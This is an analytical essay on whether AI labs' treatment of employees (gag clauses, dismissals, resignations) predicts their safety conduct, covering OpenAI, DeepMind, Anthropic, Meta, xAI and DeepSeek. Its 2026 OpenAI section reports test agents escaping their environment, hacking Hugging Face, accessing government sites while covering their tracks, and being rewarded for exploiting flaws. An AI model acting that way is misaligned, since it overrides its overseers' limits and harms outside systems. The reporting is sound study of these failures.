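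OpenAI kept control over what its external testers could publish. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to submit their work for approval before publication, and treat anything they discover by using an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR (2026), which tested the later GPT-5.6 Sol under these conditions, stated at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. Readers could therefore take the approval requirement into account, whereas the exit agreements had forbidden any such warning.

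| When it happened | Conduct | When outsiders learned | Position relative to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to May 2024 | Superalignment team denied most of its promised computing power | 17 to 21 May 2024 | Earlier conduct, partly known by 17 May |
| Before 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o tests squeezed into one week | July 2024 | Earlier conduct, revealed later |
| By April 2025 | Testing time reportedly cut from months to days | April 2025 | Later conduct, worse |
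| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 released without a safety report | April 2025 | Later conduct, worse |
| April 2025 | Safety framework revised | April 2025 | Later conduct, mixed |
| By July 2025 | More detail on outside evaluations | July 2025 | Later conduct, better |
| Mid-2025 | Fuller cooperation with METR on GPT-5 | Mid-2025 | Later conduct, better |

### Would the agreements have improved a forecast?

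An outsider in May 2024 already had reasons to be pessimistic about OpenAI's safety conduct. OpenAI's board had briefly dismissed Altman six months earlier for not being "consistently candid" with it. On the day of Piper's report, Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of the superalignment team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The exit agreements are useful to a forecaster only if they add information beyond this evidence.

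They would probably have helped with one forecast, that more bad news about the recent past was on its way. If a company has paid hundreds of people to keep quiet, it is reasonable to guess that some of them know something discreditable. Within two months, reporters had published detailed accounts of the missing computing power and the rushed GPT-4o tests. (Leike's posts pointed the same way, particularly on computing power, so the agreements deserve only part of the credit.)

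The agreements were less useful for predicting what OpenAI would do next. Suppose Leike's posts lead an outsider to put a 70% chance on OpenAI loosening a published safety rule within a year, and a 50% chance on its cooperation with outside testers being worse by the end of 2025. If the outsider then learns of the agreements and gives them a likelihood ratio of 2 for both predictions, the forecasts rise to 82% and 67%. A standard score for a forecast is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. OpenAI did loosen a rule, which improves the first score from 0.09 to 0.03. But its cooperation with testers got better, which worsens the second from 0.25 to 0.44, so the outsider would have done better overall by ignoring the agreements.

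The probabilities are invented. The second mistake could be avoided with a narrower reading of the exit agreements, which is that they showed OpenAI wanted to control what people said about it, not that it was careless in general. Someone who read them that way would have expected something like the approval clause in OpenAI's testing contracts. But this is easy to say in hindsight, and approval clauses may be common at other labs.

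The successful forecast is also less impressive because someone could have made it without knowing anything about OpenAI's contracts. The Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anyone who had predicted in 2024 that every leading lab would loosen its promises under competitive pressure would have been right about OpenAI.

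The case does not support the claim that changes in treatment come before changes in conduct. OpenAI had used lifelong nondisparagement terms since at least 2017, according to the canaries post, and the equity provision since 2019. The same terms were in force in 2023, when testers had six months with GPT-4, and in 2024, when they had a week with GPT-4o. They were gone by 2025, when the time for testing reportedly fell again. The terms therefore can't have been an early warning that testing would get shorter.

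Departures fit the timing better. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left after the superalignment team's two leaders, Leike and Sutskever. If cautious people leave and nobody replaces them, decisions should get worse some months later, and the reports of April 2025 fit that. But those reports fit growing competition just as well, and the departures can't easily explain why OpenAI became more open with METR.

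Publicity also makes it harder to tell whether the agreements predicted OpenAI's later conduct. OpenAI withdrew the clause within a week, and senators and journalists were watching the company after its harsh contracts were exposed. Some of the improvement in 2025 may be a response to that attention. If so, the agreements might have been a good warning of how OpenAI would have behaved had they stayed secret.

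The evidence about staff treatment and safety also comes partly from the same people. Kokotajlo helped expose the agreements, signed the open letter and appears as a critic in City AM's article on testing time. William Saunders, another signatory, told a podcast that OpenAI had rushed safety work to meet launch dates. Both may well be right, but their accounts don't give an evaluator independent measurements of staff treatment and safety to correlate.

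OpenAI is the best-known example because its exit agreements caused a scandal, partly because senior safety staff were resigning that same week. Reporters would have had much less reason to look for the exit agreements of a lab with an identical clause and careful testing. The case therefore can't show how often such a clause precedes bad conduct.

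## OpenAI in 2026: internal warnings, dismissals and resignations

By 2026 OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism, and some of its researchers were publicly criticising it under their own names. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the 2024 case, this one includes a serious harm to outsiders with a known date, so we can ask what outsiders knew about OpenAI's treatment of its staff before the attack, and whether anything they learned afterwards helped them predict what the company did next.

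### The January dismissal

In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. A few weeks earlier she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety, Sayidali and colleagues write. The product was AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to a summary of a Wall Street Journal report by the radio station KFGO. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false". The week the story came out, a researcher resigned over ChatGPT's advertising strategy, which she thought could manipulate users.

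Of the year's disputed dismissals, only this one could have helped an outsider predict the July attack, and it would not have helped much. Both women objected to products that OpenAI's managers had knowingly decided to sell, whereas in July the agents did something the managers didn't know about. An outsider who believed the executive's account might reasonably have expected OpenAI to push other products past its safety staff, but would have had no particular reason to worry about its test environments.

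The outsider also couldn't tell whose account was true. Suppose a lab that doesn't retaliate has a 10% chance of a serious incident within six months, and a lab that does has a 20% chance. An outsider who thinks OpenAI's stated reason is as likely to be true as false should forecast 15%. Doubt about the motive halves an already modest increase in the forecast, from 10 percentage points to 5.

### The warnings before the attack

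OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. A monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

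According to press reports of 29 September, two employees had also warned executives about monitoring and security months before the attack. These reports are weaker evidence than the June alert, which OpenAI acknowledges.

Neglected warnings did come before the harm, at least in the case of the alerts. That alone doesn't show that neglect predicts harm, because a company that runs many agents also gets many alerts. Suppose it receives 100 similar alerts in a year, only one of which signals the start of a break-in, and it ignores 20, including that one. If it had picked the 20 at random, it would still have had a one in five chance of ignoring the dangerous alert. To find out whether OpenAI was unlucky or careless, an evaluator would need to know how many alerts it ignored, how many it investigated, and what each group led to.

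The same problem affects the employees' warnings. At a company where hundreds of people worry about safety, somebody will have warned about almost anything that later goes wrong. The warnings would be much stronger evidence if the two employees had identified the weakness that mattered in July and executives had refused their request to fix it.

The attack is also a poor example of frightened staff keeping quiet, because the monitoring tool raised an alert and the two employees reportedly took their concerns to executives. The company had the information and failed to use it. Better protection for whistleblowers would not have fixed that by itself, and it would not have prevented an engineering mistake. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools failed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented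 the Hugging Face breach*.

Ignoring a security alert is poor safety conduct, so an evaluator who also scores it as poor treatment of staff counts one failure twice. Ignoring an employee's warning is harder to classify. It is partly poor treatment of staff, because it can discourage others from speaking up, but it is also partly the safety lapse that the evaluator is trying to predict.

Outsiders learned of the missed alerts in late August and of the employees' warnings in late September, so neither could have helped them foresee an attack in July. The disclosures were more useful as a sign that more bad news about the recent past would emerge, as the exit agreements had been in 2024. On 1 October the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites and covered their tracks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says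 three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The newspaper adds that models from Anthropic and Google were also involved in incidents after July, so some of that bad news would have come out at any lab that looked for it.

### An open company in September

OpenAI did not appear to be trying to silence people in the weeks after the attack. It let the nonprofit METR examine internal records. Two METR employees and a contractor from another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. On 12 September Altman promised to expand outside evaluators' access.

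Staff were also speaking freely. In July over a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. On 10 September Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, warned about the danger of racing toward AI that improves itself.

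OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model, Astra 6.1, because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. This is only modest evidence of caution, since a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. Giving METR access is better evidence, because OpenAI could have published only its own report but instead let outsiders read records that were likely to embarrass it. Six days is a short time to investigate such a large incident, though, and METR itself called the investigation brief.

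### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people. It told the news agency AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal identified them as Balesni, Korbak and Wang. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that the Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

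Balesni and Korbak had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

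Balesni says that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. His job required talking to people outside the company, because it included persuading rival labs to keep their models "monitorable", meaning that people can still read a model's written reasoning and catch it planning something harmful. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that board members and senior executives knew about Balesni's work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

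Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes, according to the letter.

The three also deny leaking information for a September article about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's latest Astra model. They write that they had no motive to do so, because the article undermined their efforts to get labs to agree on limits. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and say that OpenAI never raised it with them.

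OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with their letter's recommendations to keep outside auditors, preserve monitorability and let safety researchers talk openly.

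Nobody has publicly established which outside group received what. AFP reported that the violations included work involving an organisation that evaluates AI models. A week later, OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. The two accounts are compatible if contact with an evaluator was one violation among several. But an outsider can't tell from them whether the three did the same thing, whether anything they shared was confidential, or whether METR was the recipient. METR declined to comment. If Wang's account is complete, her case involved no outside group.

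### Was it retaliation?

All three had publicly criticised the AI industry or their employer within a month of losing their jobs. The timing looks suspicious, but how much so depends on whom we compare them with.

Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI has 4,000 employees and 400 of them speak out about safety. If it dismissed three employees without regard to their opinions, the chance that all three would be outspoken is about one in 1,000. If it dismissed them for speaking out, the chance is 100%. The likelihood ratio in favour of retaliation is therefore about 1,000, which would settle the question.

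But most of those 4,000 people never talk to outside safety groups and so have little opportunity to tell them too much. Suppose that only 20 employees do so regularly, and that 15 of them are outspoken, since people who care about safety tend to take such jobs. Three people drawn at random from these 20 would all be outspoken about 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.5, enough to raise a 30% suspicion of retaliation to about 52%. The nature of the job is a confounder here. It gives people both strong views about safety and more chances to break the rules on information. (It doesn't explain Wang's dismissal, if the reason was an inbox that she used for recruiting.)

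Better evidence would come from the details of how OpenAI reached its decision.

| Evidence | Suggests retaliation | Suggests a justified dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | OpenAI wrote or reinterpreted it after the conduct | Staff had a clear written rule beforehand |
| Similar cases | Uncritical staff did the same and kept their jobs | Uncritical staff did the same and lost them |
| Start of the investigation | Soon after the September posts, with no leak to explain it | Before the posts, or after a specific security alert |
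| Reasons given | Vague and only spoken | Specific, written and open to reply |
| Severity | One minor lapse | Repeated breaches after a warning |

OpenAI says its policies were clear, but Korbak and his colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. Both could be right if OpenAI had a clear general confidentiality policy that didn't cover what staff could tell an investigator the company had invited in. In that case, dismissal would seem a harsh response to an honest mistake, even if OpenAI wasn't trying to punish criticism.

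There are few similar cases. Silicon UK reported that in spring 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. This suggests that OpenAI already treated leaks as grounds for dismissal. But Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, so his case doesn't show how the company treats people with no connection to safety. OpenAI also dismissed Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, but that allegation is too much more serious to show much about how the company handles ordinary lapses. The most useful comparison would be with a salesperson who told a customer too much about an unreleased model.

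OpenAI can fairly withhold some of what it found, because describing the leaked information would spread it further. But it could still give a dismissed employee a written explanation, or show the file to its board's Safety and Security Committee, which also received the letter. If Korbak's account of the lack of a written explanation is accurate, outsiders should count it against OpenAI.

Even SB 53, which can shift the burden of proof to the developer, might not settle the question. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law protects safety disclosures only if they concern catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A complaint about erotica on ChatGPT probably doesn't qualify. Korbak would have to show that routine messages to METR counted as reports of such a risk, though he describes them as just part of his job.

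OpenAI's motive for the dismissals hardly affects how the remaining staff will behave, because they don't know it either and will act on what they believe. Wang wrote that the message to her former colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. If they agree with her, they will say less to METR even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for all three dismissals. A justified but badly explained dismissal can therefore suppress warnings as effectively as retaliation does. The motive matters much more when using the dismissals to predict how OpenAI's leaders will treat other obstacles, such as a test result that would delay a release.

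### What the dismissals added to a forecast

By 1 October, outsiders already knew that OpenAI had neglected warnings before the July attack. The dismissals came almost three months after the attack, so they couldn't have helped anyone predict it, but they could still have improved forecasts about the following months.

Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, and in mid-November it announced agreements with METR and three other embedded assessors. The dismissals were therefore not a sign that OpenAI was about to shut outsiders out. As with the exit agreements, publicity may have changed the company's conduct, since OpenAI had publicly repeated its commitment while journalists were asking about the dismissals.

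The dismissals more directly support a different forecast, that OpenAI's staff will become more guarded with the assessors. The next person in Korbak's job may send every message through a lawyer. The neglected alerts give no reason to expect this, so on this point the dismissals do add to what outsiders already knew. Assessors could test the forecast by recording how long OpenAI takes to answer their questions and how often employees volunteer information.

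### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

A resignation is weaker evidence of bad treatment than a dismissal, because the employee chose to leave. But Robinson's is arguably better evidence about safety, because it involves no disputed misconduct and Robinson had an unusually good view of OpenAI's testing. Writing the safety reports meant asking every team what it had tested and found. However, "broken" could mean anything from skipped tests to bad management, and Robinson said it during a public argument about AI safety, which may have influenced the wording and the attention it got.

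OpenAI's reply is hard to assess, because a company can strengthen its controls and still have a culture in which people ignore alerts. The cancellation of Astra 6.1 gives the reply some support. If Robinson's departure matters as Hirschman's theory suggests, the quality of OpenAI's safety reports should fall over the following year. The reports are public, so outsiders might compare how many tests each one describes, how often OpenAI discloses a failed safeguard, and whether each report appears by the release date. If the reports stay as good, Robinson's resignation was a poor guide to this part of OpenAI's conduct.

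### The official inquiries

On 30 September, the day before news of the dismissals broke, the Washington Post reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened a broad investigation into AI safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation's scope was unclear, according to The Straits Times. It doesn't prove that either company did anything wrong, and because it covers both companies, it doesn't help an outsider tell a careful lab from a careless one.

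California may be able to learn more about the July attack than it can tell the public, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

An official investigator could still answer some questions that outsiders can't. OpenAI's files should show when it began investigating the three employees, what its policies were at the time, how it treated other people who broke them, and what executives did with the warnings they reportedly received before July. But the FTC may never ask about the dismissals if it only examines the security of OpenAI's test environments.

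## Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Five more labs allow a rough comparison, since OpenAI's record alone can't show whether other labs that treat their staff harshly also handle safety badly. A case fits the prediction if, in the same period, a lab treated its staff harshly and handled safety badly, or treated them fairly and handled safety well.

Reporters have covered Google DeepMind's staff closely but know very little about DeepSeek's, and much of what they know about any lab comes from people in dispute with it. Because reporters look hardest at troubled labs, cases where a lab's treatment of its staff doesn't match its safety conduct deserve more attention than cases where it does.

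### Google DeepMind

Two Google DeepMind researchers resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work, which prompted British colleagues to check their contracts for a lifelong nondisparagement clause, according to International Business Times UK. The Washington Post reported that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to Orwell's *1984* (summarised in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced*).

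Many of them had to sign the clause to get the job. OpenAI gave people its agreement as they left and put their equity at stake. No such threat appears in the reports on DeepMind. But a clause in an employment contract also binds people who leave on good terms, and staff accept it before they know whether they will have anything to criticise.

Google told the Post that it does not plan to enforce the clause after people leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google has begun removing the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that, later that week, a Google executive told British staff the company will not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving.

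"Will not" is better than "does not plan to", but neither statement changes anyone's contract, and future managers could decide differently. Even clauses that no court would enforce can keep people quiet. The clause may have come from a lawyer's template, but that doesn't explain why Google has freed new hires from it and not existing staff, who know far more about its models. A letter releasing everybody, like the one OpenAI sent in 2024, would settle the matter.

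Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned on 20 October, criticised Google publicly before she had any such assurance. She had worked on saving electricity in power grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's contract to provide cloud computing to Israel, and that she stopped working the day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired, but that being sued by Google was a different kind of risk. She spoke despite the clause, but outsiders don't hear from people who stay silent because of it.

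Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in late 2020 during an argument with managers over publishing a research paper. She said Google had fired her, but Google said she had resigned. Fortune (2021) reports that Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, a few months later, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its three dismissals in 2026.

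Some disputes at Google have nothing to do with AI safety. The Future of Life Institute lists a lawsuit by William Huesman, a former Google Cloud director, who alleges that his supervisor blacklisted him for reporting misconduct that included drunkenness at work. Even if his claims are true, they are weak evidence of how Google tests its models. A company as big as Google will always have such disputes, so counting them would make it look worse than a small lab that treats its staff the same way.

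#### The responsibility team

In August 2026 news broke that Google was moving a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation. The move would put the team closer to Google's lobbyists, and some employees worried that it would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team assesses Google's Gemini models for chemical, biological, nuclear and other risks, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds the concern that testers could lose access if they no longer work alongside the people who build the models.

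Testers who report to the head of a product team are under pressure to pass the product, so the move could protect them. But global affairs also has a reason to want good news, because it has to defend Google to governments. Schuett's proposed audit team would report to the board for this reason. A reporting line is weak evidence by itself, and outsiders would learn more by checking whether the team can still delay a release and whether Gemini's safety reports become less detailed.

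#### Google's conduct

Breese writes that the Pentagon contract lets the US military use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal. Alex Turner, a researcher who left over the deal, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign and largely ignored warnings that it would. Turner had sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nobody had acted on it when Google signed.

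Whether working for the Pentagon is bad safety conduct depends partly on one's politics. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to similar contracts, Fortune (2026) reports. A dropped promise is easier to judge, and in February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance technology, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. According to the same article, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google abandoned the project. Google has therefore become less willing to give way to its staff, although the 2026 protest was also much smaller.

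Google also had a lapse closer to ordinary safety work. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published one some weeks later. TIME reported that August that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking an international commitment.

However, Hassabis has called for a standards body within the US government that would regularly evaluate frontier models, according to the forum post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. This is some evidence in the company's favor, but asking for regulation places little burden on a company until the regulation is enacted.

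Google's clause and its dropped promises are consistent with a link between staff treatment and safety conduct. The clause is probably at least three years old, since it bound Liguori, who joined in May 2023. But it could not have served as a warning, because it became news only in November 2026, after Google had dropped the pledge, signed the contract and announced the team's move.

Other resignations provide less evidence than they seem to. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left DeepMind in September 2026 after raising concerns about safety and the pace of AI development, according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. Chughtai warned that progress may be outpacing research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This criticism applies to the whole industry, and an employee could make it at any lab, however well the lab treated them.

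### Anthropic

Anthropic gave up its nondisparagement terms more than two years before the protest at DeepMind. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

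For people who had already signed, this was a promise not to enforce the terms, much like Google's. But Anthropic made its promise publicly and in writing, so a former employee can show it to a lawyer. The timing makes it a little less impressive, because Anthropic began removing the terms two weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's, when keeping them had become embarrassing.

The Future of Life Institute found no public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at Anthropic in the second half of 2025, and notes that the company endorsed SB 53 that September. Late in the year, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Anthropic was about to publish its whistleblowing policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so, after OpenAI. Karl Koch, who founded a group that campaigns for such policies, was pleased that Anthropic had not been forced into this by a scandal.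 He also wanted to see whether the company would publish figures on how often staff use its reporting channel and on the outcomes of their reports, which OpenAI had not promised to do.

Those figures would be more useful than the policy, because any lab can copy good wording from a rival, and SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous reporting channel.

Koch also said that one AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, but he wouldn't name the company. An evaluator therefore can't attribute the letter to any particular lab or rule any lab out.

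#### Coxon's resignation

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

Coxon's resignation counts against Anthropic's safety conduct, because a former employee judged it irresponsible. It also counts slightly in favour of how Anthropic treats its staff, because Coxon could leave and say so. An evaluator who takes every angry resignation as evidence of bad treatment will reach the opposite conclusion about staff treatment here. The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% while employed there, though he judged current models low-risk.

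Still, this record of tolerance is short. OpenAI's researchers were saying similar things in early September 2026, and by October three of them had lost their jobs for disputed reasons.

#### Anthropic's conduct

Anthropic's safety conduct looks better than most. The Future of Life Institute ranked it first in July 2025. Fortune reports that it was also the only leading lab to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web. Because the refusal lost Anthropic business, it is better evidence of the company's safety conduct than a published principle would be.

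Anthropic's commitment to pause doesn't fit this pattern. The company had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, it has since weakened or dropped its promise, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors carried on. He may be right, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise.

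Anthropic had given up its gag terms and Google had not, yet both weakened their commitments to pause. None of these four labs held firm, so this outcome can't show whether employment contracts predict safety conduct. The labs did differ over the Pentagon's terms, but only one took a different position from the rest.

### Meta

Meta has gone further than Google and enforced a nondisparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025, and Meta obtained an arbitration order that stopped her from promoting it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the British member of parliament Louise Haigh said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke the order. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must abide by it. Transformer reports that when she appeared on stage in London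 that autumn with the writer Cory Doctorow, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

Enforcing a contract clause is much stronger evidence than merely having one. Wynn-Williams had left Facebook in 2017, so Meta's present managers chose to use an old contract that they could have ignored. Transformer suggests that the company took a harder line on former staff after Joel Kaplan replaced Nick Clegg as head of global affairs. If so, the case supports the theory that the same leaders shape both staff policy and safety conduct. However, the book is about Facebook's politics and executives and contains little about how Meta tests AI. Meta also disputes its accuracy.

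The US National Labor Relations Board also ruled that some of Meta's nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses were illegally broad, according to the Future of Life Institute. Most of the other complaints against these five labs are not regulators' findings.

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025, alleging that the company had ignored serious security failings and retaliated against him for reporting them. His claims remain unproven, and Meta denies them and says he left because of poor performance. The best-known Meta whistleblower, Frances Haugen, copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to regulators and the press in 2021.

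Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta was also installing software on American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Meta confirmed this and said the purpose was to train AI agents to use computers, not to assess anyone's performance. If that is true, the software is poor evidence of how Meta treats dissent. Staff may still worry, since keystroke records would also show who had been writing to a journalist.

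Meta's clearest lapse in AI safety conduct came in 2025, the same year as the order against Wynn-Williams. In August Reuters obtained internal rules that permitted Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. In October it announced layoffs that included hundreds of AI staff. Transformer cites reports that the cuts especially affected the people who reviewed projects for safety and privacy risks.

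Of the five labs, Meta therefore best fits the idea that staff treatment predicts safety conduct, though its staff practices probably didn't cause the chatbot lapse. Staff from several departments had approved the chatbot rules, so management didn't need a whistleblower to learn about them. Leaders' impatience with objections could explain both the rules and the pursuit of Wynn-Williams. The layoffs of risk reviewers should count only once, as either staff treatment or safety conduct.

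### xAI

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the chatbot Grok. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told the staff who train Grok, whom it calls tutors, to install monitoring software called Hubstaff on their own computers. The software can record which websites and applications people use during working hours. xAI told staff that it would give a clearer picture of their work, and after complaints it let some of them wait for a company computer.

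The tutors who write and grade examples for Grok are far easier to replace than the engineers who design it, so their treatment may reveal more about management's habits than the engineers' treatment does, though software that checks whether people are working has little to do with protecting secrets or finding critics. It suggests that xAI doesn't trust its tutors to work unsupervised, and many call centres distrust their staff in the same way.

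Another leak that month concerned "Project Skippy", for which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to teach Grok about human emotions. The Future of Life Institute notes that anonymous staff objected that the consent forms gave xAI "perpetual" rights to the data, and that the company had not responded publicly by late 2025.

In the same month, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network, and xAI apologised. A day after those posts, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. In January 2026, regulators in several countries opened investigations after Grok produced sexualised images of real women and of children.

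xAI is another case in which harsh treatment of staff accompanied poor safety conduct. But knowing about the monitoring software on tutors' computers would hardly have improved a forecast of that conduct, because by the end of July 2025 anyone could see from Grok's posts that xAI's safeguards were weak.

#### The lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in June 2026 bears more directly on safety. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks in Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The suit names xAI and SpaceX as defendants. iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Kim had been due to discuss some of his concerns internally when his employment ended. Two days after the filing, xAI had not publicly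 answered the allegations in detail, and no court had ruled on them.

If Kim proves his account, his case will bear on the question about as directly as a single case can, because an engineer will have lost his job for warning about the safeguards on a product that later harmed people, or already had. A dismissal before the image scandal of January 2026 might have warned outsiders, but they learned of the dispute only in June. If he was dismissed after the scandal, the case would show how xAI reacted to criticism once the damage was public.

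The planned meeting could be important because a manager who cancels a safety discussion by dismissing the speaker looks guilty. But xAI may have decided on the dismissal before anyone arranged the meeting. Dated emails would show which came first, and a lawsuit, unlike a newspaper article, can force a company to produce them.

Kim's reported warnings are also so broad that they are hard to use for prediction. They covered misinformation, bias, security vulnerabilities, harmful outputs and whether the existing safeguards were adequate, so almost any later failure would match one of them. The same is true of the employees' warnings at OpenAI.

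### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, became famous in January 2025 for a cheap and capable model. That March, The Information reported that the company had restricted some employees' travel abroad and that its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports. DeepSeek gave no public explanation.

Confiscating engineers' passports would be a sign of seriously bad management at a Californian lab, but DeepSeek's managers may have had little choice. Two weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. If DeepSeek's managers did have little choice, the restriction reflects the Chinese government's priorities and is not evidence of whether the managers would listen to a worried engineer.

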